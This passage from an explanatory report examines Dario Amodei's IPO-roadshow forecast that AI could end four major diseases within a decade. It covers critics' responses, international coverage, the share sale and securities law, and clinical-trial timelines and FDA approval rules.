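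Law put the point in more extreme terms, writing that "the data exists for <1% of biology". He did not explain what he was counting, and the total amount of data that biology might yield seems hard to measure, so the number is best read as "very little". The worry is still serious, because an AI model that learns from published results will have the same gaps they do. Amodei would reply that powerful AI could design and run the missing experiments. Whether that would fill the gaps within ten years depends on how many experiments there are and how long each one takes, and neither side gave an estimate.

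### Too many diseases under one name

Marcus objected that "cancer is more than one thing" and would take more than a decade to eradicate. He called the idea of curing mental illness that quickly "absolute fantasy". The writer Alheli Picazo replied to a post about Amodei's forecast with "That's not how mental illness works".

Amodei expects in his essay that AI will pursue a very large number of discoveries at the same time. He did not promise a single cure for cancer, which this objection would rule out. The variety of cancers still makes his prediction harder to fulfil, because each type may need its own treatment and trials, and success against one type is little evidence of success against another.

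Picazo did not elaborate, but it is hard to say what "curing" depression in a whole population would mean. Doctors diagnose most mental illness from what patients feel and do, with no blood test or scan to confirm it. Its causes include biology but also events such as losing a job or a relative, which will keep happening. Picazo and Marcus are not psychiatrists, and the early coverage relied far more on cancer specialists and drug developers than on people who treat mental illness. Heart disease got even less attention, and Topol, a cardiologist, did not single it out.

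### Doubts about Amodei's motives

Some critics focused on Amodei's motives. Melinda B. Chu, a doctor at Saint Louis University who researches medical AI, thought he was building excitement about the share sale, and the biotech executive Rami Elghandour said the pitch reeked "of desperation", TechSpot reported. Marcus and several people he quoted compared Amodei with Elizabeth Holmes, the founder of Theranos.

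Chu also said Anthropic had shown no sign that it would itself contribute meaningfully to these goals, according to 新浪网. That goes too far, because in an update on 27 October Anthropic reported research partnerships with six organizations that develop medicines, and drug discovery programmes of its own. It acknowledged that most of this work was preclinical, meaning the treatments had not yet been tested in people. The examples Ramesh picks out are rare childhood diseases, including forms of muscular dystrophy, and none is on Amodei's list. So Anthropic had begun to contribute, but its results gave investors little reason to expect that cancer would be eliminated.

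### Partial agreement

The critics differed widely in how firmly they rejected the ten-year timeline and in what they expected instead. The table lists the views of those who said the most about medicine.

| Critic | View of the ten-year timetable | What he expected or thought realistic |
|---|---|---|
| Karl Lauterbach, former German health minister | Impossible | AI could bring benefits |
| Eric Topol, cardiologist | Impossible | "Very optimistic" about AI's effect on health |
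| Dave Ricks, chief executive of Eli Lilly | "Not likely" | Steady, incremental progress |
| Nicolas Kirchuk, chief executive of a cancer drug company | Very hard | Advanced cancer as a chronic disease |
| Rod Wong, physician and investor | Development has steps nobody may skip | Much shorter timelines |
| Rich Law, critic on X | "Hyperbolic" | A few better drugs, slightly faster |

Stephen Davis, who described himself as a lifelong cancer biologist in the drug industry, dismissed the prediction as "BS" without offering an alternative.

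Ricks's "not likely" is a much weaker verdict than "impossible", and someone could reasonably say it of a forecast they gave a 5% chance or a 30% chance. He also said that the outcome would be "amazing". He disagreed about the pace, since he expected AI to help his industry gradually. Law and Wong both expected AI to speed up drug development, but Law expected a slight gain and Wong a large one. On that question, Wong may be closer to Amodei than to Law.

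Kirchuk, who made the most specific forecast, thought it realistic to turn advanced cancer into a chronic disease, "like HIV". Combinations of antiviral drugs made HIV a chronic disease from the mid-1990s, and people who start treatment early can now expect to live almost as long as people without the virus.

Keeping patients with advanced cancer alive for decades on treatment would still not make the prediction come true. Drugs have not made HIV a relic of the past. About 40 million people live with the virus, and more than half a million a year die of related illnesses, many of them because they did not get the drugs in time. If cancer treatment worked this way, more people would be living with the disease, and hospitals would have more cancer patients to look after than they do today.

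### Supporters and Anthropic's reply

Amodei also had some support, though little of it addressed the medical details. The @ns123abc post that spread the clip was enthusiastic, using the word "accelerate", a slogan of people who want AI to advance faster. The post had 13,300 likes by Marcus's count, but people like posts for many reasons, including to save them or to encourage an argument.

On the day the video came out, Reece, a software developer, called Amodei's remarks "the most compelling justification for Anthropic's approach" that he had seen. He meant the whole passage, including the part about risk and public trust. But he doubted that it would work out that way, because too much "doom and gloom" might make people distrust every AI company. He did not say whether he believed the forecast about disease.

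Other AI executives had also made optimistic forecasts. In the week before the video, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that AI would make significant progress in biology and health over the next 12 to 18 months and might eventually make death a choice, according to TechSpot. The same article repeats a claim by Shyam Sankar, the chief technology officer of the software company Palantir, that some AI researchers have taken up smoking because they are so confident that AI will cure cancer.

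Reporters also cited Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who has said that AI could shorten drug development from about ten years to months or weeks. But as Ramesh noted, Hassabis accepts that predicting the structure of proteins is only one part of making a medicine, and that researchers must still show that a compound works and does not cause harmful side effects. Protein structure prediction, DeepMind's best-known success in biology, therefore supports Amodei's claim that AI will speed up discovery more than his claim that the diseases will disappear.

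Anthropic told Business Insider that it had opened a laboratory in San Francisco to explore how AI could support basic biological research, according to 박. This is a modest reply to the critics, because basic research comes before the search for a drug, and Anthropic neither defended nor withdrew the ten-year date in its statement. Amodei's 2024 essay still has the best answers to the objections about trials and data, but his critics were responding to a short clip and mostly did not discuss those answers.

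### Doubts before November

Scientists had expressed similar doubts for months. By May 2026, the physician Emilia Javorsky had written a paper called *How AI Can and Can't Cure Cancer*. She directs the Futures Program at the Future of Life Institute, a group that works on the risks of advanced technology. According to *Why Superintelligence Won't Cure Cancer*, a Center for Humane Technology podcast episode about the paper, she argues that the promise of a superintelligent AI curing cancer does not hold up under scrutiny. Javorsky, who has worked on clinical trials and lost a parent to cancer, also believes that AI could revolutionize medicine if people build it in the right way. Her employer campaigns against the race to build superintelligence, though, and the promise of a cancer cure is one of the main arguments for that race.

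The Information's August report *Why Scientists See AI Leaders as False Prophets* opens with Topol, who considers himself a "superfan" of Hassabis and was delighted to get his endorsement for Topol's book *Super Agers*. When Topol posted in November that he thought the ten-year goal out of reach, his view was more persuasive because he admires the head of one of Anthropic's main rivals in AI and has built much of his career on using new technology in medicine.

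Amodei attracted a different criticism that month, after he wrote that actually curing cancer was the way to win the public's trust. On 18 August, *治好癌症，大家就会相信AI？* (辰辰, 2026), an article from the Chinese company NetEase, reported that people were mocking him for thinking it would be so simple. They doubted whether a cure would make people trust AI companies, not whether AI could find one.

### Coverage by country

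The story reached several countries within two days, but much of the coverage drew on the same few reactions. On 11 November, Business Insider published a report by Truman Dickerson that gathered responses from doctors and a biotech executive. Constantin cited it the next day and led with Lauterbach. In South Korea, 박 relied on it for both the prediction and Anthropic's comment. 新浪网 carried a story from the Chinese financial news service 财联社 that quoted Lauterbach and Chu, and TechSpot also included Chu's post. Someone who read all of these articles might mistake the repeated quotes for separate responses from doctors around the world.

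American coverage ranged from mockery to neutral summary. TechSpot opened with the word "Facepalm" and pointed out that AI had not yet cured any disease. Ramesh, writing for The American Bazaar, called it an open question whether treatments would arrive within a decade. By about 20 November, just after Anthropic's shares began trading, coverage had shifted to money. CBS News' *Anthropic is betting AI can help conquer disease* reported that experts thought Claude Science, which Anthropic presents as a drug discovery tool, could open up lucrative business.

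In India, the Hindi newspaper Jagran led with the promise in a headline that translates roughly as "even incurable diseases like cancer will be a thing of the past in ten years", then called this a big claim by Anthropic's chief executive. Shrivastav, in the English-language Free Press Journal, gave more space to the drug industry's doubts, quoting Jeff Leiden, the executive chairman of Vertex Pharmaceuticals, who called such projections "complete BS". But Ramesh's account shows that Leiden was talking about a different claim, that AI could cure 90% of human diseases within seven years.

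Chinese outlets tended to soften the forecast while also reporting the backlash. 新浪网 reported in its headline that AI "may" conquer the diseases within ten years, and its story carried a hashtag about accusations of hype. In Spain, the medical newspaper Redacción Médica was openly dismissive in *Amodei (Anthropic) promete que la IA curará el cáncer* (2026). The headline has the scientific community telling Amodei "señora, suélteme el brazo", or "madam, let go of my arm", a Spanish joke for brushing off a pest. The newspaper complained that prophecies about AI and medicine keep coming, and said scientists found this one unconvincing.

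MIT Technology Review returned to the subject on 4 December with more reporting on the drug industry. It said Amodei was hiring biologists and buying biotech companies, and argued that the technology industry had never created a successful drug company. According to Newsroom America's summary, a drug maker also needs factories, regulatory specialists and a sales force of several thousand people. This is a useful addition to the argument about trials, though Anthropic could avoid some of the problem by working with companies that already have all three.

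The article also quoted Chris Boshoff, Pfizer's chief scientific officer, who said the company already uses AI "for everything". His examples included drafting documents and summarizing thousands of safety reports from the 140 countries where Pfizer sells its drugs. The company has built its own generative model, FLOWR. "This isn't solved in a day by AI," Boshoff said, describing the technology as "creeping into everything we are doing every day".

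Boshoff was talking about Pfizer's work and did not give a date for the end of any disease. He mentioned a goal of doubling the number of promising drugs that Pfizer can successfully test in late-stage studies. That would be a remarkable improvement for a large drug company, but Amodei's argument depends on all of biology and medicine moving about ten times as fast.

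## Does it matter that the prediction was part of a share sale?

Amodei was speaking to people deciding whether to buy shares in his company. That changes the legal rules that apply to his words and gives people a reason to discount his confidence, but it doesn't affect whether medicine can end the four diseases by 2036.

### The offering

When the roadshow began, Anthropic planned to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each, under the Nasdaq symbol ANT. It sold more shares than planned, at $83 each. That price valued the company at $1.5 trillion, according to AP's *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026). Private investors had valued it at $965 billion in May, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026). The table compares the plan with the totals Anthropic (2026) announced on 20 November. The option in the table allowed the underwriters,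 the banks running the sale, to buy extra shares.

| | Plan on 10 November | Final result |
|---|---|---|
| Price per share | $70 to $78 | $83 |
| Shares, without the option | 825 million | 980 million |
| Extra shares under the option | Up to 123.75 million | 147 million |
| Amount raised, without the option | $57.8 to $64.4 billion | $81.3 billion |
| Amount raised, with the option | Up to $74.0 billion | $93.5 billion |

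Even without the option, the sale beat the previous record of $75 billion, which SpaceX raised in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Before fees, Anthropic received about $91.6 billion of the $93.5 billion, and existing shareholders received the rest. Seven of Anthropic's suppliers, including Nvidia and Google, bought another $26 billion of shares privately at the same price.

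Trading began on 19 November. The shares rose by as much as 34% and closed at just over $97, 17% above the offering price, while the main US indexes fell to seven-month lows (Stan 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*).

These figures don't show how much the prediction about disease was worth. It was one sentence in a 42-minute video, and investors had plenty of other reasons to buy. *Anthropic launches IPO roadshow with $64B fundraising goal* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter alone.

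### What the law says about forecasts

Under Rule 433 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a live roadshow talk counts as an oral communication, but a recording counts as a written offer, called a free writing prospectus. A company going public must file the recording with the SEC unless it lets anyone watch a version of it. Companies usually meet that condition by posting the video online, as Anthropic did.

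A free writing prospectus may add to the registration statement but must not conflict with it. Amodei was much more confident in the video than the founders were in their letter, but that is not clearly a conflict, because the two don't contradict each other on any fact.

The main source of liability is section 12(a)(2) of the Securities Act of 1933. It lets people who bought shares in an offering sue the seller if a prospectus or roadshow misstated a material fact or was misleading because it omitted one. Buyers do not have to prove that the seller meant to deceive them, but the seller can escape liability by showing that it did not know of the error and could not have discovered it with reasonable care. A buyer who wins can return the shares and get the purchase price back with interest. People who bought later on the Nasdaq would generally have to rely on Rule 10b-5 instead and prove intent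 or recklessness.

In 1995 Congress created a safe harbour that protects public companies from private lawsuits over their forecasts. It applies if the company attaches meaningful warnings to the forecast, or if the person suing cannot prove that the speaker knew it was false. It does not cover Amodei's prediction, because Congress excluded statements made in connection with an IPO. If he repeated the prediction on a call with shareholders next year, with the usual warnings, the safe harbour would probably cover it.

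That exclusion does not make the forecast unlawful. A buyer would still have to show that it was untrue or misleading, and courts have long held that specific warnings elsewhere in the offering documents can keep a forecast from being misleading.

The leading case on opinions is *Omnicare*, which the Supreme Court decided in 2015. It concerned section 11 of the same act, which covers registration statements, but courts have applied its reasoning more widely. An opinion can be untrue if the speaker does not hold it, or if it contains a false statement of fact. It can also mislead if the speaker leaves out important facts about its basis. For example, a company that says it believes its conduct is legal may mislead investors if its lawyers have told it the opposite.

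A court would probably treat Amodei's whole sentence as an opinion, even though "I think" comes directly before the date, because nobody in 2026 can know which diseases will exist in 2036. His long record of similar forecasts suggests that he believes this one. The sentence could still be misleading if, for example, Anthropic had found in an internal study that ten years was far too short and had kept that from investors. None of the critics who responded to the video pointed to anything like that. They cited the length of clinical trials and the gaps in biology, both of which are public knowledge.

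Courts also dismiss claims based on puffery, meaning statements so vague and upbeat that no reasonable investor would rely on them. Amodei's remark that "we can create an age of miracles" is a good example. The prediction is harder to classify. It names four diseases and a deadline, so it is more specific than most puffery, but "relics of the past" has no agreed meaning. Amodei also did not say that Anthropic would make the treatments or earn anything from them. Someone suing would therefore have to explain why a reasonable investor would have thought the prediction important to the value of the shares.

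The SEC allowed the sale to go ahead on 18 November, but it neither approves the shares nor vouches for the accuracy of the prospectus, as Anthropic had to state on the cover of its registration statement. Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote to Amodei about the offering in October, before the video came out, and Stan describes her concern as volatility and risk to the financial system.

### What the prospectus says about medicine

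In the prospectus, the part of the registration statement written for investors, Anthropic presented the life sciences as a market. It wrote that the world would spend more than $2 trillion on pharmaceuticals in 2026, and that its customers, biotech partners and own researchers use Claude to discover and develop drugs. It was also building AI agents to help scientists at each stage of that work, according to pharmaphorum's *Anthropic sets out its biopharma ambitions in IPO doc* (2026).

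The $2 trillion figure measures what patients, insurers and governments pay for medicines. Drug companies spend only a fraction of that on research, where most of Claude's work for them would be. The market would also shrink if the video's prediction came true, because cancer and heart disease account for a large share of spending on drugs. The American company Gilead earned about $19 billion from its hepatitis C cures in 2015 but less than $4 billion in 2018, partly because competitors had arrived and partly because cured patients need no more treatment. A company that cured cancer could still make a fortune, but investors can't assume that its profits would last.

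Nine of the world's ten largest drug companies each paid Anthropic at least $100,000 in the 12 months to 30 September, according to *一家“一人药企”被Anthropic收购，AI巨头为何纷纷杀入制药业？* (刘, 2026). Those minimum payments total only $900,000, which is trivial for a company with $17 billion in quarterly revenue. The total may be far higher, but Anthropic did not report separate revenue or spending for its life sciences business. CBS News nevertheless said that curing diseases was the company's plan for sustaining growth and making a profit.

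刘 reported that Anthropic also warned investors about risks in its life sciences business, including laboratory accidents, regulatory breaches and failed drug research. Failed research is the most relevant risk here, and it is the normal outcome for any single project, since most drug candidates that enter human trials never reach the market. The warning does not contradict the prediction, because Anthropic's own projects could all fail while other companies succeed. But someone who watched only the clip would expect the end of cancer, whereas the prospectus alone gives the impression that medicine is a promising but uncertain sideline.

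Such warnings are routine, though this filing has more of them than most. Risk factors take up 93 of its 335 pages, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's filing, according to *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026).

### Is this like Theranos?

Elizabeth Holmes's company, Theranos, claimed to run a wide range of medical tests on a few drops of blood. Marcus wrote that Amodei's promises "would have made Elizabeth Holmes blush", and the writer Geoff Shullenberger saw "at least some parallels". The journalist Charlotte Alter asked why Holmes is a fraud and Amodei is not, if she said that Theranos "can" test blood, he says that AI "can" cure cancer, and both mean only that it may one day be possible.

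Holmes was making a claim about the present. Theranos led investors to believe that its device already worked, while the company was running most of its patients' tests on machines made by other companies. An honest tour of the laboratory would have shown them otherwise. In January 2022 a California jury convicted Holmes on four counts of defrauding investors, and a judge later sentenced her to more than 11 years in prison. Amodei was predicting what AI would do within a decade, and nobody who heard him could have thought that Anthropic already had a cure for cancer.

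A forecast can still be fraudulent, though. According to the SEC, Holmes told investors that Theranos would bring in more than $100 million in 2014, and it made little more than $100,000. Prosecutors treated such projections as part of the fraud because she knew how little business the company had. Amodei's case would be comparable if he were hiding something similar, but he set out many of the obstacles in his 2024 essay, and Anthropic has said publicly that most of its drug work has not reached human trials.

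The products differ too. Theranos's main product did not work as the company claimed, whereas Anthropic has a product that businesses pay billions of dollars a month to use. If Anthropic misled investors as Holmes did, it would more likely do so in a claim about the present, such as how many drug companies use Claude or what Claude has discovered. The critics Marcus quoted did not dispute any of those claims.

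Alheli Picazo's narrower argument holds up better. She argued that the more fantastical AI executives' predictions are, the stronger the case against trusting the executives or their products. Even an honest person can lose credibility this way. Amodei had similarly admitted in August that promises to cure cancer strike most people as a deception.

### Amodei's incentives

The critics have a stronger argument when they say that Amodei stood to gain if investors believed him. Anthropic sold about 1.1 billion new shares, so each extra dollar on the share price brought it about $1.1 billion more. Amodei also had a personal stake, because he and the other six co-founders were selling shares of their own. According to Deutscher, these were worth about $250 million per founder at the expected price. At $83 a share, an equal split would have given each founder about $280 million before fees and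 tax.

The share sale could have influenced Amodei's prediction without his lying. Someone who honestly thinks the four diseases could disappear in anywhere from 8 to 30 years has a good reason to mention the 8 when selling shares. The founders acknowledged a related problem in their letter, in a passage Turner quoted. They wrote that encouraging AI's benefits to society and guarding against its harms partly conflict with "the natural incentives" of a for-profit business.

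The deadline makes the incentive stronger, because Anthropic has its money now and nobody can prove the prediction wrong until 2036. New shareholders will also have little power over Amodei if they feel misled. A company owned by the co-founders holds 50.1% of the votes on most matters that go to shareholders, and a trust whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic chooses most of the board. Amodei's reputation gives him some reason for caution, and Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that Anthropic lists that reputation among the risks to its business.

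Retail investors are the most exposed because few of them can ask a biotech analyst whether ten years is realistic, as a large fund can. Anthropic set aside up to 20% of the shares for them, according to *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (Revell, 2026).

Amodei has said much the same since an essay in October 2024, two years before the share sale. That is good evidence that he did not invent the forecast for the sale. It is weaker evidence that money had no influence on it, because Anthropic was already raising billions from private investors in 2024. Amazon announced a further $4 billion investment the month after the essay came out.

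His forecasts were also only partly consistent, because they became firmer over time. The reports in which they are no longer conditional on powerful AI date from September 2026 onwards, after Anthropic announced in June that it intended to go public. The firmest version came in the video. The timing fits the critics' explanation, but AI also improved very quickly in 2026, and he may have become more confident. An investor could reasonably conclude that Amodei believes the forecast and still treat "less than a decade" as the optimistic end of what he believes.

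## Can a new treatment be tested and approved in time?

A drug that enters human trials before November 2028 and moves at the usual pace could win approval before Amodei's deadline, and a few drugs have gone much faster. Ending a disease takes longer, because companies must manufacture the drug and doctors must get it to nearly everyone who needs it. Most candidates fail, and a failure in the early 2030s would leave little time for another attempt.

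### From target to approval

Development starts with a target, usually a protein that seems to drive the disease. Researchers look for a molecule that changes how the target behaves, improve the molecule, and test it in cells and animals to find a safe dose. *Changing R&D models in research-based pharmaceutical companies* gives older industry averages of 4.5 years for discovery and one year for preclinical testing. The company developing the drug then asks a regulator for permission to test it in people. In the United States, the company files an investigational new drug (IND) application with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which has 30 days to object.

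The trade association BIO put the average time from the start of phase 1 to approval at 10.5 years for the decade to 2020. *Valuation of Medical Innovation in Orphan Diseases* divides this into 2.3 years for phase 1, 3.6 for phase 2, 3.3 for phase 3 and 1.3 for the regulator's review.

Measuring each successful drug from start to finish gives a shorter time than BIO's figure. In *Use of Expedited Regulatory Programs and Clinical Development Times* (2023), Wong, Mooghali and colleagues examined 340 drugs that the FDA approved between 2015 and 2022. Drugs in none of the agency's programmes for speeding up development spent a median of 7.2 years in human testing, or 8.3 years including review. For drugs in at least one programme, the medians were 6.0 and 7.0 years. BIO's figure is probably higher because it is an average, which a few very slow drugs can raise, and because some drugs skip or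 combine phases.

*MIT Technology Review*'s figure of seven years for human testing is therefore about right. One of the posts Marcus collected gave a median of 10 years from first human test to approval, but it covered only the 20 most recent approvals.

These times describe only the drugs that succeeded. *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?* (Chancellor, 2024) found that 6.7% of candidates entering phase 1 reach the market, based on data for 2014 to 2023. About 47% pass phase 1, 28% of those pass phase 2, 55% of those pass phase 3, and regulators approve 92% of the applications that follow. If regulators approved every application, the overall share would rise only to 7.3%. Phase 2 has the lowest pass rate because it is usually the first good test of whether a drug helps patients.

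| Disease area | Share of phase 1 candidates approved | Median years from first human testing to approval, standard route | Same, with an expedited programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 4.7% | 7.7 | 6.3 |
| Heart disease | 6.0% | 7.0 | 8.2 |
| Neurology | 5.3% | 8.7 | 6.0 |
| Psychiatry | 8.8% | 8.7 | 6.0 |
| All diseases | 6.7% | 8.3 | 7.0 |

The success rates in the table come from Chancellor and the times from Wong and colleagues, who grouped cancer with blood disorders, heart disease with diabetes and high cholesterol, and neurology with psychiatry. Expedited heart drugs look slower than standard ones, but there were only eight expedited ones, so this may well be chance.

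Cancer drugs have a low success rate partly because of competition. Chancellor notes that many companies develop similar cancer drugs and drop those with poor commercial prospects, including some that might have worked. The success rate for all diseases has fallen from the 10.4% reported in a 2014 analysis, partly because companies now look for signs of benefit in phase 1 and abandon weak candidates sooner. That saves time and money, but it also means that companies are already dropping many of the weak candidates that are easy to identify.

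Animal results are a poor guide to what will work in people. *Analysis of animal-to-human translation* followed 281 treatments for at least ten years after their first published animal study. Half reached a human study, and 5% won approval. Only 1% of the 166 treatments for diseases of the circulation, including stroke, were approved, and none of the 16 for mental health. Three of the 15 cancer treatments (20%) were approved, but that is a small sample. The better laboratory models and simulations that Amodei hopes for could therefore help a great deal.

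### Counting back from November 2036

If human testing takes seven years, it must start by 10 November 2029 to finish by the deadline. A year of review moves the latest start to November 2028. If manufacturing and uptake take another two years, testing must start by November 2026, the month Amodei made the prediction.

The table repeats this calculation for a fast case and a slow one. The fast case uses the testing time of adagrasib, a lung cancer drug, and allows eight months for a priority review, which is the FDA's six-month target plus two months to accept the application. The slow case uses the average stage lengths for 2011 to 2020.

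| Case | Human testing | Review | Latest start for approval by 10 November 2036 | Latest start with two years for uptake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 2.9 years | 8 months | April 2033 | April 2031 |
| Middle | 7 years | 1 year | November 2028 | November 2026 |
| Slow | 9.2 years | 1.3 years | May 2026 | May 2024 |

Two years for uptake is optimistic. The hepatitis C cures mentioned earlier became available in the United States in 2013 and 2014, and they work in more than 90% of patients after a few months of pills. Almost a decade later, only about a third of Americans with a diagnosed infection had cleared the virus. High prices, insurers' restrictions and the difficulty of reaching patients who rarely see a doctor all delayed treatment. These cures are a counterexample to Amodei's argument that medicines, once developed, generally reach the people who need them, unlike many other technologies.

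Discovery and animal testing take another 5.5 years. If AI could cut that to one year, starting now, human trials would begin in December 2027 and, in the middle case, approval would come in December 2035, 11 months before the deadline. If the same work had to wait for powerful AI to arrive at the end of 2028, approval would slip to the end of 2037. Unless trials become much faster, most of the drugs that could transform these four diseases by 2036 must therefore already exist as candidates or appear within the next year or two.

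This schedule has no room for failure. The drug that entered trials in December 2027 would reach the end of an average phase 2 in late 2033. If it failed then, a replacement that entered trials the next day and moved as quickly as adagrasib would win approval in mid-2037.

Amodei's answer would be to test many candidates at once. If each independently had a 6.7% chance of approval, testing 50 would give a 97% chance of at least one approval. But candidates for the same disease are often based on the same theory of its cause, so all 50 could fail if that theory is wrong.

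### Are trials slow because drugs are weak?

The statistics of trial size support Amodei's claim that weak drugs are a large part of why trials are slow. For a trial that compares the average result in two equal groups, a standard formula for the number of patients is:

n per group = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

In this formula, d is the drug's effect in standard deviations, a measure of how much patients' results normally vary. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false positive to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size. For a small effect (d = 0.2), the formula gives 392 people per group. For a large effect (d = 0.8), which is four times the size, it gives 25, about a sixteenth as many.

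If hospitals recruited 20 patients a month, the large trial would take more than three years to fill and the small one less than three months. With 18 months of treatment and follow-up, the large trial would last about 57 months and the small one about 21.

The formula does not include the time needed to follow each patient. If patients needed five years of follow-up instead of 18 months, the trial of the stronger drug would still take more than five years. Asimov Press' *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* makes the same point about chronic diseases, which can take years or decades to cause disability, organ failure or death. It adds that slow trials discourage investors, who may prefer diseases with quicker results even if AI finds equally good drugs for slower diseases.

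How long a trial takes depends on what the drug is supposed to do. Doctors may see a tumour shrink within weeks, but need years to learn whether patients live longer. People who recover from depression may relapse after a trial ends, so showing that a treatment cures it means following them long after they feel better. If 1% of healthy volunteers would normally develop a disease each year, a trial of a preventive drug with 25 people in each group would probably have no cases in its first year, even in the placebo group. Testing even a very effective preventive drug would take hundreds or thousands of volunteers, and more time if people had to take it long before symptoms begin.

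Detecting rare harms also requires large trials, however well the drug works. If none of the 25 patients who took a drug had a particular side effect, researchers could be 95% confident only that it affected fewer than about one patient in nine. To rule out a harm that affects one person in 1,000 with the same confidence, they would need about 3,000 patients with no cases. Someone dying of cancer might reasonably accept that uncertainty, but it would be much harder to justify for a pill that millions of healthy people took to prevent dementia.

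The strongest example in Amodei's favour is imatinib, a drug for chronic myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. Its first human trial began in 1998, and the FDA approved it in 2001 because patients' blood counts improved so much. Prasad and Makary (2026), in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval*, note that the later fall in deaths was visible in national statistics. But imatinib was quick to test partly because blood counts respond within weeks. Scientists had also spent decades tracing the disease to a single abnormal protein, and they have not traced Alzheimer's disease or depression to one.

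Imatinib is only one drug, so the FDA's breakthrough programme is a better test of the claim. It covers drugs whose early results suggest a substantial improvement over existing treatments. According to Wong and colleagues, these drugs spent a median of 5.2 years in human testing, two years less than drugs outside the expedited programmes. This supports Amodei's view that better drugs move faster. But 5.2 years is still much longer than the year or so he estimated for the whole process, although future drugs could be much more effective than today's breakthrough drugs.

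Some delays have little to do with the drug. The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) found that ethics reviews, contract negotiations and other requirements can add up to 13 months before the first patient enrols. HHS's *Operation TrialBlazer* (2026) also cites research that found 45% of changes to trial plans were at least partly avoidable. These figures support Amodei's claim that bureaucracy causes part of the delay, though much of it is in companies and hospitals rather than at the regulator.

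### The COVID-19 vaccines

The Covid-19 vaccines are the best evidence that testing can be fast. Pfizer and BioNTech gave theirs to the first volunteers in April 2020, and the FDA authorized it for emergency use less than eight months later, in December. The FDA gave it full approval in August 2021. Testing and approval usually take seven or eight years, so emergency authorization saved more than six.

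Companies developing COVID-19 vaccines overlapped the phases of testing, and manufacturers began production before they knew whether the vaccines worked. Governments took on much of the financial risk by ordering doses in advance. The trials also produced results faster than cancer or dementia trials can, because the virus spread so quickly. The main Pfizer trial, with about 43,000 participants, recorded 170 cases in under four months, 162 of them in the placebo group.

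Amodei thought the COVID-19 vaccines arguably should have taken about two months. Volunteers in Pfizer's trial received two doses three weeks apart, and researchers began counting cases a week after the second. Even if the largest trial had started on the first day, researchers would have had only about a month to count cases. Two months would have been realistic only if researchers had deliberately infected volunteers or regulators had accepted much weaker evidence.

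The FDA accepted some uncertainty about safety when it authorized the COVID-19 vaccine. Half the trial participants had been followed for less than about two months after their second dose. Doctors did not recognize a rare side effect, inflammation of the heart muscle that mostly affected young men, until 2021, after millions of people had been vaccinated. During the pandemic, the vaccine's benefits still greatly outweighed the harm.

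### Surrogate endpoints and single-arm trials

Since 1992 the FDA has been able to grant accelerated approval to drugs for serious diseases, based on a surrogate endpoint that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. The company must then run further trials to confirm the benefit. Wong and colleagues found that drugs given accelerated approval spent a median of 4.9 years in human testing, 2.3 years less than drugs outside the FDA's expedited programmes. Part of the difference may come from the kinds of drugs that qualify, many of which treat cancer.

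The risk of accelerated approval is that the expected benefit never appears. In 2008 the FDA gave accelerated approval to Avastin for advanced breast cancer, after a trial in which it delayed tumour growth. Later trials found a smaller delay and no evidence that patients lived longer, and the agency withdrew that approval in 2011. For more than three years, patients had taken a drug with serious side effects for a benefit that further testing did not confirm. The FDA has also used accelerated approval for Alzheimer's drugs that remove amyloid.

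Cancer researchers can save more time with a single-arm trial, in which every patient gets the new drug. This works best when tumours almost never shrink by themselves, because any shrinkage is then probably due to the drug. Adagrasib, for example, won accelerated approval in 2022 after tumours shrank substantially in 43% of the 112 patients in its main analysis. Its human testing took 2.9 years, compared with a median of 7.2 years for the other new rare-disease drugs in *Clinical development and marketing application review times for novel orphan-designated drugs*.

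The trial had no comparison group, so it could not show how much longer patients would live with the drug. A later randomized trial found that adagrasib held the cancer back for a median of 5.5 months, against 3.8 months with chemotherapy. Adagrasib is useful and reached patients unusually fast, but it does not cure lung cancer. Trials without a comparison group are much less useful for depression, because many patients get better on a placebo or with time.

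### New rules in the United States

In February 2026 Prasad and Makary, then senior FDA officials, announced that the agency would by default require one main trial for approval instead of two. They calculated that an inert substance would pass one trial by luck 250 times in 10,000, and two trials about 6 times in 10,000. They argued that knowledge of how a drug works, and other supporting evidence, can now make up for the missing trial.

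The risk of relying on one trial depends on what share of the drugs in testing work. Suppose companies run main trials of 1,000 candidates, and each trial has an 80% chance of detecting a real benefit. If half the candidates work, about 3% of the positive results will be false. If only one in ten works, 22% will be false. Requiring two positive trials would bring the share below 1% in either case. Supporting evidence would also lower the risk, but a large number of promising-looking AI candidates, most of them ineffective, would raise it. The Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* (2026) warns that faster discovery will bring pressure for shorter or smaller trials, and in some cases for no traditional trial of effectiveness.

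The change will probably save less time than it seems to. BioPharma Dive reports that more than half of the 49 new medicines of 2020 already relied on one main trial. Cancer and rare-disease drugs were especially likely to do so, so AJMC expects the new standard to matter more for common diseases. Companies also often run two main trials at the same time, so dropping one saves money and reduces the number of patients needed more reliably than it shortens development.

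The officials also kept the right to ask for a second trial when a drug's mechanism is unclear, or when a trial measures a short-term, surrogate or easily changed outcome. Many psychiatric drugs fit that description. Al-Faruque (2026) reported in *Experts react to FDA’s shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs* that former FDA officials had raised concerns about how the agency developed and announced the policy.

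The detailed draft guidance that followed in June was more cautious. By then, both officials who had announced the policy had left their posts. The guidance listed one trial with supporting evidence as the first option but did not explicitly make it the default, according to Ropes & Gray's *HHS Operation TrialBlazer* (2026). If a company relies on one highly persuasive trial, the FDA wants that trial to measure a meaningful outcome, such as death or irreversible illness. Measuring such outcomes makes the evidence stronger but can take longer.

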